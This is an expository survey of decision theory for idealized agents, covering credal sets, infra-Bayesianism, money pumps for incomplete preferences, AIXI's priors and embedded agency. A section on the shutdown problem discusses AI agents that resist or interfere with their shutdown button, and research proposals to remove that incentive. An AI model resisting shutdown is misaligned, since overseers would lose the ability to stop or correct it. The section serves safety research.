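Unanimity does not rank taking the umbrella against leaving it, but the agent has to do one or the other. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatized a different rule, which ranks each option by its lowest expected utility across the credal set. Leaving the umbrella scores 6.0 and carrying it scores 7.2, so the agent carries it. Every option has a score, so the ordering is complete.

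Gilboa and colleagues suggest that an agent can use both rules. It could convince any reasonable person of the preferences that follow from unanimity, and nobody could convince it that its preferences from the worst-case rule are wrong. They concede that the worst-case rule is an extreme way to fill the gaps. The agent could instead choose one probability from the set and maximize expected utility.

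The worst-case rule violates independence. Suppose ticket F pays 1 unit of utility if it rains, ticket G pays 1 unit if it does not, and the credal set contains every probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.7. Each ticket has a lowest expected utility of 0.3, so the agent is indifferent between them. Independence requires it to stay indifferent if we mix each ticket with F by tossing a fair coin. Mixing F with F leaves F, which still scores 0.3. But if the agent gets G on heads and F on tails, its expected utility is

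0.5(1 − p) + 0.5p = 0.5

whatever the probability p of rain. It therefore strictly prefers this mixture.

This preference is defensible because the mixture protects the agent against its ignorance of the weather. The rule still satisfies independence when both options are mixed with a prize that does not depend on the state, since this changes both scores in the same way.

The violation leads to a loss when the agent makes decisions in sequence. Suppose the agent holds the mixture, which it values at 0.5. Once the coin lands, it holds a single ticket. If it updates each probability separately and the coin carries no information about the weather, it values that ticket at only 0.3 and will exchange it for a certain 0.35. This happens whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the agent ends up with 0.35 in place of a mixture it valued at 0.5. An agent that foresees this will pay up to 0.15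 to cancel the later offer, as in the money pump for independence.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed a theory of learning, called infra-Bayesianism, that builds on the worst-case rule. An ordinary Bayesian learner has a prior over hypotheses, each of which gives an exact probability for everything the learner might observe. Guarantees that the learner will learn to act well usually rest on the assumption that one of these hypotheses is true, which is unrealistic for an agent much smaller than its world.

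An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a credal set. Suppose an agent observes a sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0 and the others come from a process too complicated for it to model. The agent can adopt the hypothesis that every second bit is 0, which is the set of all probability distributions that give this probability 1. The hypothesis is correct even though it does not describe the other bits. If the agent learns that the hypothesis is true, it can choose a policy that does well whatever the other bits are.

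Kosoy and Appel also change how the agent updates, so that it keeps to its plans. When it chooses, the agent still counts what it would have received if events had gone differently. In the ticket example, suppose the coin lands tails, so the agent has F but would have had G on heads. Keeping F is worth 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. Exchanging it is worth 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5(1 − p), which is only 0.325 in the worst case, so the agent keeps the ticket. Formally, each member of the set has two parts, a measure over what can still happen and a constant for the utility of what no longer can. An outcome the agent can no longer reach therefore affects its choice. Gustafsson rejects this because he holds that only the options still open should matter.

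In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy examine how fast such an agent can learn. A model assigns each decision a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes, and the agent does not know which model is correct. In each round the agent makes a decision, and nature chooses any distribution from the set the correct model assigns to that decision. Nature's choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent's regret is the difference between the reward it could have guaranteed by knowing the correct model and its expected reward.

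Appel and Kosoy prove upper and lower bounds on this regret. The bounds do not match, but they are close enough to determine in which problems regret can grow no faster than the number of rounds raised to some power less than one. If regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, for example, the average regret per round after 10,000 rounds is a tenth of what it was after 100. Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to linear bandits, where rewards depend linearly on the decision, and to reinforcement learning with a finite table of states. They improve on the best earlier bounds in both cases, but do not address how much computation the agent needs. The guarantee also assumes that one of the agent's credal sets is correct. This is much weaker than assuming an exact hypothesis is correct, but a very broad set may guarantee little.

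### Does avoiding losses require completeness?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* argues that an agent whose choices fit no utility function must be following a dominated strategy. In one example, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades all 8 apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, having lost 3 apples and gained nothing. No fixed exchange rate explains her trades, since she first gave 4 apples for each orange and then traded an orange away for 2.

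Alice could also have avoided this loss by refusing to trade. Her preference ordering could have a gap between apples and oranges, leaving her with no exchange rate between them, and she could still keep all her fruit.

Thornley argues that none of the theorems usually cited in this debate shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker establish which orderings have a representation, but not that agents with other orderings incur losses. Dutch book arguments restrict beliefs rather than preferences, and the complete class theorem assumes completeness from the start. The dispute is partly about what counts as a coherence theorem. Yudkowsky includes any result that connects some way of avoiding self-defeat with some kind of consistency, and he describes his own examples as intuitive arguments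 rather than proofs. Thornley's objection to the conclusion about expected utility still applies under that definition.

The remaining argument for completeness is the money pump. In the simplest one, the agent starts with the egg and can trade it for the album, then trade the album for the egg minus a dollar. The agent has no preference against either trade, so it may accept both and lose a dollar, but its preferences don't require it to.

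Gustafsson has a pump that is meant to force the loss. The agent has the egg and knows that it will get up to four offers:

1. It can pay $1 to keep the egg and end the trading.
2. If it declines, it can pay $2 to do the same.
3. If it declines again, it can exchange the egg for the album.
4. If it declines that too, it can exchange the egg for the album minus $1.

At the last offer, the agent may choose either option. Declining the third offer could therefore leave it with the album minus $1 and could not lead to anything it prefers to the album, so a cautious agent accepts the album. At the second offer, the agent then has a gap between the egg minus $2 and the album, so it may choose either. Declining the first offer could therefore cost it $2 and could not lead to anything it prefers to the egg minus $1, so it pays the dollar, although it could have kept the egg for free.

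Thornley replies that the agent can adopt a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has declined the album will not accept the album minus $1, and one that has declined to pay $1 will not pay $2. The agent can safely decline all four offers. Thornley proves that if an agent has transitive strict preferences and knows which offers are coming, it can follow this policy without ever acting against a preference.

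Gustafsson argues against such a policy on the grounds that options the agent has already rejected, like sunk costs, should not affect its later choices. This is persuasive when the agent prefers one of the remaining options, but less so when it has no preference between them, because the policy then only breaks a tie. Thornley also points out that the question for machines is what capable agents will do, which an argument about what rationality requires may not answer.

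Sami Petersen developed the policy into a formal rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). The agent discards any available plan that is worse than another, then follows one of the remaining plans that was also not worse than any other plan at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent that uses this rule and plans by backward induction avoids dominated plans, even when it is uncertain about events. The agent's preferences need not be transitive, as long as no cycle contains a strict preference.

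Past choices might still gradually fill the gaps. An agent that chooses the album over the egg plus a dollar can no longer exchange the album for the egg alone, so it behaves as if it preferred the album. Petersen replies that the agent could have chosen a different plan at the start. A mule that cannot compare hay with water becomes predictable once it walks towards the hay, but its preferences have not changed. For agents that do not foresee all their options, Petersen proves a limit on how many gaps can close. A commenter on the post objected that the rule merely moves all the filling to the first moment, when the agent selects its plan.

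John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents* (2023) that agents will want to fill the gaps in their preferences. In their example, John and David share a pizza and exchange it only if both prefer the new topping. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy, while David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. Together they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a gap between anchovy and each of the other toppings. They will therefore refuse to trade mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni.

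Both can gain from a contract in which John accepts some exchanges of mushroom for anchovy, and David accepts some exchanges of anchovy for pepperoni. Suppose they would otherwise get mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 40%. If each kind of exchange happens an extra 10% of the time, the figures become 20%, 30% and 50%, so the net effect is that pepperoni replaces some of the mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell show that whenever there is a gap of this kind, some choice of probabilities for the two concessions makes such an exchange possible. They conclude that only a utility maximizer has no reason to change its preferences.

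Wentworth and Lorell present this argument as intuitive rather than rigorous, and note that John and David plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. The argument also assumes that an agent always keeps what it has when it faces a gap. An agent that follows Petersen's rule may accept anchovy to get pepperoni later, so it can make the same gain without changing its preferences.

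### Using gaps to make agents shut down

Thornley's interest in gaps comes partly from the problem of keeping artificial agents from resisting shutdown. An agent that expects to achieve more by continuing to run has a reason to resist. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposed removing this reason by giving agents incomplete preferences. The agent would prefer one trajectory, meaning everything that happens until it shuts down, to another only if both were the same length. It might prefer collecting five coins to four before an early shutdown, but have a gap between four coins with an early shutdown and ten with a late one.

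The agent's lack of preference between short and long trajectories has to be a gap rather than indifference. If the agent were indifferent between every short trajectory and every long one, transitivity would make it indifferent between four coins and five in a short trajectory, and it would stop caring about coins. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proves that, under some further conditions, an agent with such a gap maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. It therefore has no reason to give up anything to delay its shutdown.

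*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also uses gaps, but in a model where a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences. The person's choice of act includes an instruction on whether to shut down, and preferences about this instruction must be independent of preferences about everything else.

Thornley and several colleagues have tested a way to train the agents he proposes. Their method reduces an agent's reward if it keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* reports that simple agents moving around a grid learned to vary the length of their trajectories while pursuing their goal effectively within each length. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to deep reinforcement learning in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They score an agent's neutrality by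 how evenly it chooses between lengths, and its usefulness by the share it collects of the coins available at its chosen length.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that these agents perform badly when a longer trajectory would be better for everyone. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game, or press a button that extends the game and collect 100. An agent that chooses each length half the time averages 50.5 coins instead of 100, but still gets a perfect score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness. They acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

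Thorstad also doubts that shutdown is as hard to achieve as Thornley suggests. Thornley's theorem assumes that an agent does not care whether it interfered with its shutdown button, only about what happens afterwards. An agent that respects people's wishes would care, and would also treat a request to shut down as evidence that continuing could do harm. Thornley, however, thinks it would be difficult to train agents to avoid interfering with the button.

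The loss of coins in Thorstad's example depends on the score for neutrality, which requires even odds. An agent with a gap can choose the longer game every time without acting against its preferences. But such an agent would be hard to tell apart from one that prefers the longer game, unless someone tested whether it would pay to get it.

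## Priors over possible environments

An agent can have coherent preferences and still start from absurd beliefs about the world. Deciding which prior it should start from is simplest if the agent has unlimited computing power. Such an agent can calculate any digit of π, so all its uncertainty is empirical. Around 1960, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior for this case that covers every hypothesis a computer program can express and favours those with short programs.

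### Solomonoff's mixture

Suppose the agent observes a sequence of bits and wants to predict the next one. A predictor ν assigns each finite string x a probability ν(x) that the sequence begins with x. For an ordinary probability measure, ν(x) = ν(x0) + ν(x1), because a sequence that begins with x must continue with 0 or 1. Solomonoff's theory also allows semimeasures, for which ν(x) can be greater than ν(x0) + ν(x1).

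The probabilities a predictor assigns to the next symbol can sum to less than one because each predictor corresponds to a program that reads random bits and prints a sequence, and some programs get stuck and print nothing more. No algorithm can pick out the programs that never get stuck, so a complete list of predictors has to include the others. Each semimeasure ν on this list is lower semicomputable, which means a computer can produce estimates that rise towards ν(x), though there may be no way to tell how close they are.

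Solomonoff's mixture is a weighted sum of all these predictors:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x).

Here K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν on a chosen universal machine, a computer that can run any program. Each extra bit of program length halves a predictor's weight. After observing x, the agent assigns probability ξ(x1)/ξ(x) to the next bit being 1.

The initial weights matter less as observations come in. Suppose there are two hypotheses, one that the bits come from a fair coin and one that they alternate between 0 and 1, and the second starts with 2^−10 times the weight of the first, or about a thousandth. Each bit that fits the pattern has probability 1 under the second hypothesis and 1/2 under the first, so it doubles the second's relative weight. After ten such bits the two hypotheses have equal weight, and the agent expects the pattern to continue with probability 3/4.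 After twenty, the alternating hypothesis has 1,024 times the weight of the coin, and that probability is about 0.9995.

The same reasoning bounds the mixture's errors. If a program of k bits computes the whole sequence, then ξ gives the first n bits a probability of at least 2^−k, however large n is. This probability is the product of the probabilities p₁, p₂, … that the mixture gave to each correct bit, so the sum of −ln pₙ is at most k ln 2. Since 1 − p is never more than −ln p, the total error, the sum of the 1 − pₙ, is also at most k ln 2. For a ten-bit program, the bound is about 6.9 over an infinite sequence.

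*Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) states this bound with an added constant, which covers other versions of the mixture. It also gives Solomonoff's result for random sequences. If a program of k bits computes the true probabilities, the expected sum of the squared differences between these and the mixture's probabilities is at most (k ln 2)/2, plus a constant.

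### AIXI

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's mixture to an agent called AIXI. In each period AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which is an observation and a reward. An environment specifies how likely each sequence of percepts is, given the agent's actions. AIXI's prior is a mixture of all lower-semicomputable environments, again weighted by simplicity. AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected total reward under this mixture. Later rewards usually count for less, so that the total stays finite.

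AIXI learns to predict what happens when it follows its own policy, but it may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. Its prior therefore matters much more than the prior of an agent that only predicts.

### Choosing the universal machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. One universal machine can run another's programs using a compiler, a fixed piece of code that translates between them. Changing the machine therefore changes K(ν) by at most the length of a compiler and the bound on prediction errors by only a constant, but that constant can be large. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that if a machine has no programs of m bits or fewer, the theory cannot guarantee fewer than m errors.

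AIXI has no similar protection. Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, some universal prior makes AIXI follow it almost regardless of what happens. They construct this "dogmatic" prior by adding an environment that behaves exactly like the original mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates.

Suppose the prior gives this threatening environment ten times the weight of the original mixture, rewards are scaled so that the best possible total is 1, and the agent expects a total of 0.2 if it follows the policy. If it deviates, it has a 10/11 chance of getting nothing, so its expected total is at most 1/11, or about 0.09. The agent therefore follows the policy. Its observations never reduce the threatening environment's relative weight, because both environments predict the same percepts as long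 as the agent follows the policy. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, the agent could keep following a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, even though random guessing would get half right.

A second construction makes AIXI indifferent between all its actions if it cares only about the first m periods. Leike and Hutter modify the universal machine so that every program begins with m extra bits, which scramble the agent's first m actions before the environment receives them. All scrambling patterns are equally likely, so the agent's percepts in those periods do not depend on what it does. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a third bad prior, called the Gödel prior, under which a computable variant of AIXI takes no actions at all.

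These priors are unnatural, but it is hard to say what would make a prior natural. Requiring a short compiler between the chosen machine and some reference machine only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine, and it would not exclude every dogmatic prior. If the threatening environment has a thousand times the weight of the original mixture, the modified machine needs only about ten extra bits to run the original machine's programs. Compiling in the other direction takes more bits, but not many more if the policy is simple. Markus Müller tried to define a natural machine by letting universal machines simulate one another at random and looking for a stable distribution over them, but he proved that no such distribution exists.

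Avoiding dominated policies does not help to choose a prior over environments. Leike and Hutter prove that when the states are all the computable environments, no policy dominates any other. For any two policies that behave differently, there is an environment that brings both to the point where they first act differently, then rewards one forever and gives the other no reward.

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring a policy's intelligence by its expected reward under a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same prior as the test, but it can score arbitrarily close to the lowest if it uses a different one.

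Some agents reduce their dependence on the prior by exploring more than AIXI does. One of them, BayesExp, eventually performs almost optimally on average in every computable environment. But "optimal" here means the best the agent can still do from its current position, so an agent that has entered a trap it cannot escape can meet this standard. BayesExp also has to take exploratory actions even when it assigns a very high probability to disaster.

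A prior that is coherent and gives every computable environment positive weight can therefore still be unsuitable for an agent that acts. Its suitability also depends on how much weight it gives to environments that punish exploration, and no accepted principle determines that weight.

### Unbounded utilities

AIXI's total reward is bounded, but if an agent's utility is unbounded, its expected utility under a universal prior may not exist. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that gives the environment a number, receives another number and has a computable utility for each possible output. De Blanc proves that the agent's expected utilities converge if and only if its utility function is bounded.

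The proof compares how fast utilities can grow with how fast probabilities can shrink. Given an ordered list of all programs, let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs for a given input. This sequence, which is similar to the busy beaver numbers, exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each program, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that fits everything the agent has observed and then yields a utility at least as large in absolute value as the program's output. The prior probabilities of these hypotheses fall no faster than some computable function. Infinitely many of the hypotheses therefore contribute at least 1, in absolute value, to the sum that defines expected utility, so the sum cannot converge.

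More evidence does not solve the problem, because the argument uses only hypotheses that fit the evidence so far. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents that interact repeatedly with an environment and whose utility function is defined over sequences of perceptions. If that function is computable and unbounded both above and below, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, so the agent cannot use expected utility to choose between them.

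The simplest solution is to bound the utility function. One could also exclude some computable environments from the prior, or let the agent care about something other than its perceptions, in which case the theorem does not apply. An uncomputable utility function can also work. For example, if the utility of a sequence of perceptions is the length of its shortest program, utility is unbounded but its expected value is finite.

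In Jeffrey's theory, utilities that are unbounded in both directions would make the agent's probability unique. Bounding utility removes this guarantee, so an agent with a universal prior and a computable utility for its perceptions cannot get uniqueness this way.

### Death or ignorance

Hutter's theory also has to explain what happens to the probability that goes missing when a program gets stuck. The semimeasure loss at a string x is

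L(x) = ν(x) − Σ ν(xa),

where the sum runs over every symbol a that could come next. If ν(x) is 0.5 and the two possible continuations have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, the loss is 0.2.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove an extension theorem for semimeasures. If a semimeasure ν gives the empty string probability 1, exactly one probability measure over finite and infinite sequences matches it. Under this measure, the loss L(x) is the probability that the sequence stops at x, and ν(x) is the probability of all sequences that begin with x, including x itself. For example, suppose ν gives the empty string probability 1 and each bit string of length n ≥ 1 probability 2^−(n+1). The loss is 1/2 at the empty string and zero everywhere else. The matching measure gives the empty sequence probability 1/2 and spreads the other 1/2 evenly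 over the infinite sequences.

Researchers often interpret the loss literally, as the probability that the agent dies. The agent then needs a utility for every finite history, since its life might end there. In standard AIXI, that utility is the sum of the rewards received so far, so death is equivalent to receiving zero reward forever.

Wyeth and Hutter suggest that the loss could instead represent ignorance. A program that gets stuck has failed to predict what comes next, but the world may continue. The semimeasure then represents a credal set, which contains every probability measure that assigns each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. The missing probability at x can go to any of the infinite sequences that begin with x.

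To evaluate a policy in this case, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral. For a utility u that is never negative, this is

∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 to infinity.

The formula takes the probability that utility is at least b and adds it up over all levels b. If no probability is missing, the result is ordinary expected utility. Otherwise it is the lowest expected utility in the credal set, as in the worst-case rule.

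In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, an agent can choose action 1 or action 2 in each period. Its reward is 1 for action 1 and 2 for action 2, but whenever it chooses action 2, there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before it gets the reward. The reward in period t counts with a weight of 2^−t. Always choosing action 1 is worth

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

An agent that always chooses action 2 reaches the reward in period t with probability 2^−t, so this policy is worth

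2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

If the missing probability means death, the agent should choose action 1.

Under the other interpretation, the answer depends on which rewards are possible. If they can only be 1 or 2, the worst case after the predictor fails is a reward of 1 in every later period, so always choosing action 2 guarantees at least 1 per period, for a total value of 1. The second unit of reward adds 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3, so the policy has value 4/3 and the agent should choose action 2. If a reward of 0 is also possible, the worst case is the same as death, and the value falls back to 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral always equals AIXI's standard value when 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative.

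The example also shows that the zero point of the reward scale matters if missing probability means death. If we subtract 1 from both rewards, action 1 is worth 0 and action 2 is worth 1/3, so the agent now prefers action 2. As long as the lower reward is still the worst one possible, the Choquet values each fall by 1, from 1 and 4/3 to 0 and 1/3, so their order does not change. Earlier research on AIXI found that agents whose rewards are all negative seek death, since death gives them zero reward.

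Wyeth and Hutter use these results to let AIXI pursue goals other than reward. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make little difference to utility. Without continuity, there may be no optimal policy. For example, suppose an agent receives 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button in period t, and nothing if it never does. No policy is optimal because the agent should press the button eventually, but would always receive more by waiting one more period.

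The Choquet integral also has a computational advantage. If the utility function is continuous, lower semicomputable and never negative, then the value of the best policy in a lower-semicomputable environment is also lower semicomputable, so a computer can approximate it from below. This can fail if missing probability is treated as the chance of death and some rewards are negative, because finding that the agent is more likely to survive can then lower the estimated value. The advantage is modest, since existing methods could already approximate AIXI without it.

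Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match an agent's real chance of dying, and they concede that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism. Another option is Solomonoff's normalization, which rescales the probabilities of the next symbol to add up to 1. This is roughly the same as ignoring the predictors that have stopped.

### An agent inside its own hypotheses

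AIXI treats the world as something outside itself, much as Demski and Garrabrant's Alexei treats his video game. It sends actions and receives percepts, and nothing in the environment can alter its policy. This separation is unrealistic, and it undermines the guarantee that AIXI's predictions will become accurate. That guarantee requires the true environment to be one of AIXI's hypotheses, which are all lower semicomputable, but AIXI is not. If the world contains another AIXI agent, AIXI's hypotheses about the world may all be false.

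An obvious remedy is to apply Solomonoff's mixture to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so that the agent also predicts its own actions. Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, but Wyeth (2025), in a post on *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports finding no solid proof that AIXI cannot work as an embedded agent. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) therefore analysed the remedy, which they call joint AIXI, in the paper of the same name. Joint AIXI gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted its past actions well, so its choices count as evidence about the world, as they do in evidential decision theory.

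Joint AIXI can fail to learn a very simple environment, in which each percept is a copy of the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the probability it gives to the percepts so far falls towards zero, while the probability given by AIXI's own mixture never falls below some fixed positive number. This happens because the joint mixture repeatedly loses a substantial share of its probability between an action and its copy, as if the sequence might stop there. Bauwens and Kuznetsov think that this affects some versions of Solomonoff's mixture but not all.

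Wyeth and Hutter show that normalizing the probabilities prevents this failure in every deterministic computable environment, where the joint mixture's predictions become accurate whatever the agent does. They do not know whether this extends to environments that involve chance. Their negative result is also limited because it assumes that an adversary picks the actions. The sequences that cause the failure are uncomputable, and joint AIXI might never produce one.

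Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that even the normalized mixture can learn slowly. Its errors on the copied bits go to zero, and the sum of their squares is always finite, but the sum of the errors themselves can be infinite, as it is for 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. That sum is finite for an interactive version of the mixture, which takes the other bits as given instead of predicting them.

They illustrate the difference with a person who watches the sun rise every day and also receives a bit from a mysterious black box. For some sequences of bits, the person becomes ever more confident that the sun will rise the next day, but the product of their probabilities for every future sunrise is zero. In this sense, the person is certain that the sun will one day fail to rise. Without the black box, the same product approaches 1. The bit sequences that make the product zero are again uncomputable, and every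 computable probability gives them a total probability of zero.

### Making room for the agent

Adding AIXI to its own list of hypotheses does not work. Suppose two agents each have a list of policies that the other might follow. If the first adds the second's policy to its list, its beliefs change, and so may its own best policy. The second agent must then update its list, which may change its policy, and so on. A solution needs a class of hypotheses that already contains the agents that reason with it.

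*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) constructs such a class from "universes", programs that generate both the agent's actions and its percepts. A universe can contain the agent because it can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. One option is a reflective oracle, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. A program can use it to check whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if the given program consults the same oracle.

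A reflective oracle avoids contradictions when programs query it about themselves, because it may answer at random when the probability in question exactly equals the query's threshold. For example, a program could query whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1/2.

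*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that some reflective oracle is limit computable. This means that a computer can make a series of guesses that converge on the oracle's answer, but there is no general way to tell when a guess is final. The oracle cannot decide whether an arbitrary program will halt. The original proof covered programs that output bits, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends it to larger alphabets.

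Meulemans and colleagues also propose a new oracle, which answers questions about the predictions of a universal mixture, an average over programs that can consult the oracle. The mixture therefore predicts worlds that contain agents using its predictions. They prove that this oracle exists for every lower-semicomputable universal prior. Unlike a reflective oracle, it does not assign the missing probability of programs that stop producing output to arbitrary outputs. But all agents that use it must share one prior, and each can consult it only a limited number of times before acting, which rules out exact planning over an infinite future.

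With either oracle, a universe that contains these agents is one of their own hypotheses, so their predictions converge to the truth. With a reflective oracle, the total prediction loss is at most −log w, where w is the prior weight of the true universe. Solomonoff's mixture gives the same kind of guarantee for predicting bits.

The simplicity of a universe now depends partly on how similar its inhabitants are. A universe with two agents that run the same program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so the prior favours it. The agent's own choice is therefore evidence about what others will do. Meulemans and colleagues use evidential decision theory, so their agent can cooperate with its twin because it expects the twin to do the same. Their framework could also use causal decision theory, under which the agent would ignore that evidence.

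Even with these changes, the choice of universal machine can still ruin the agent's behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues adapt Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior to show that an agent planning a fixed number of steps ahead may never settle on the policy that is best by its own beliefs, even though the true universe is among its hypotheses. Agents built on reflective oracles still have unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how such an agent would treat a chance to improve itself.

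## Agents that miss logical consequences

Suppose a jar contains an unknown number of marbles, n, and an agent can have one of two tickets. The first pays $1 if n is odd. The second pays $1 if n² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8. The agent thinks n is as likely to be odd as even, so it values the first ticket at 50 cents. It sees no reason to favour any remainder from 0 to 7, so it values the second at 12.5 cents.

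The agent has not noticed that the two tickets always pay together. An odd n equals 2k + 1 for some whole number k, so n² = 4k(k + 1) + 1. Either k or k + 1 is even, so 4k(k + 1) is a multiple of 8, and n² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8. If n is even, n² is a multiple of 4, so the remainder is 0 or 4.

### Two tickets on one event

In Savage's theory, as Neth explains in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023), an agent that prefers a prize on X to the same prize on Y thinks X is more likely. But the tickets in this example are bets on the same event. If a state specifies how many marbles are in the jar, both tickets pay in states 1, 3, 5 and so on, so they are the same act. To prefer one ticket, the agent would have to prefer an act to itself, which no ordering of acts or events allows. Jeffrey's theory has the same problem, because equivalent sentences express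 a single proposition in a Boolean algebra.

Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, traces the problem to the assumption that every state is logically consistent. If the axioms of arithmetic hold in every state the agent considers possible, so do all the theorems. Lipman imagines a choice between $100 and a box that is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is a 1 and contains $200 otherwise. If the digit is not a 1, the box contains $200 in every consistent state, and the standard theory predicts that anyone who prefers more money will take it. But someone who has not calculated the digit may think there is a 1/10 chance the box is empty, and may take the $100 because they dislike risk.

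### Adding impossible states

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka pointed out in 1975 that anyone who models knowledge with possible states must either accept logical omniscience or allow some logically impossible states. Four states are enough to model the jar.

| State | n is odd | Remainder is 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | 1/8 |
| 2 | False | False | 1/2 |
| 3 (impossible) | True | False | 3/8 |
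| 4 (impossible) | False | True | 0 |

The first ticket pays in states 1 and 3, which have a total probability of 1/2. The second pays in states 1 and 4, which have a total probability of 1/8. The agent can therefore prefer the first ticket and still maximize expected utility.

*Impossible states at work* (Cozic 2005) uses impossible states to model learning by deduction. An agent that learns that φ implies ψ rules out every state in which φ is true and ψ is false, then rescales the remaining probabilities. Cozic proves that ψ is then at least as probable as φ. In his example, an agent initially gives "it is sunny" a probability of 3/4 and "it is sunny or windy" a probability of 3/8. After ruling out the impossible state, it changes these to 1/2 and 3/4.

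This method gives a strange result for the jar. When the agent learns that the two claims are equivalent, it rules out states 3 and 4. The other two states then have probabilities of 1/5 and 4/5, so both tickets are worth 20 cents. The agent's beliefs are now consistent, but it has changed its opinion about how many marbles are in the jar after learning only a theorem of arithmetic. The opinion changes because ruling out state 3 removes most of the probability that n is odd and none of the probability that it is even.

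A model with more states avoids this. Suppose the states also specify whether the two claims are equivalent for every number, and the agent gives this law a probability of 1/16. If the law holds, both claims are true with probability 1/2 and both are false otherwise. If it does not, n is odd with probability 1/2 and, independently, the remainder is 1 with probability 1/10. The second ticket is worth 1/16 × 1/2 + 15/16 × 1/10 = 1/8 of a dollar, as before. When the agent learns the law, the first ticket stays at 50 cents and the second rises to match it. The two models give the same original prices but imply different responses to a proof.

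### Deriving the states from preferences

Lipman sees several difficulties with adding impossible states to Savage's theory. The agent would have to rank many more acts. If it can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits of √2, the theory needs at least 100,000 states, although only one is possible. It is also unclear which impossible states to include, since some would be as strange as one in which 200 times 1 is not 200. Finally, Savage's theory requires sensible preferences given any event, which would include preferences among envelopes a, b and c given that a contains $10 more than b, b $10 more than c, and c $10 more than a. In 1967 Savage wrote that he was inclined to believe that removing logical omniscience from the theory would lead to paradox, though he could not show it.

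Lipman instead starts with ordinary acts and consistent information. He takes as given how the agent would rank the acts after receiving each set of information it might receive. If two equivalent pieces of information lead to different rankings, he adds a state in which one is true and the other is not.

This construction works only if the agent's preferences meet certain conditions. Say that A conveys B to the agent if A implies B and adding B to A would not change the agent's preferences. This relation has to be transitive, which excludes some realistic agents. Suppose an agent has enough time to deduce B from A, or C from B, but not to do both. Then A conveys B and B conveys C, but A does not convey C. Lipman acknowledges that the theory therefore leaves out agents that reason under a fixed time limit.

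In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009) start with an agent's ranking of simple programs, such as "if n is odd, take the dollar, and otherwise take nothing", rather than with a set of states. Each program's condition is a piece of text, so the agent with the jar can rank two programs differently even if their conditions are equivalent. *Language-based Decisions* (2021) explains that the representation theorem constructs the states and outcomes along with the probability and utility. The theorem also determines which event each description refers to for the agent, which may not be the event the theorist had in mind. *Language-based Decisions* then applies the same approach to acts that make a description true, where the agent's preferences also determine which state the agent expects the act to bring about.

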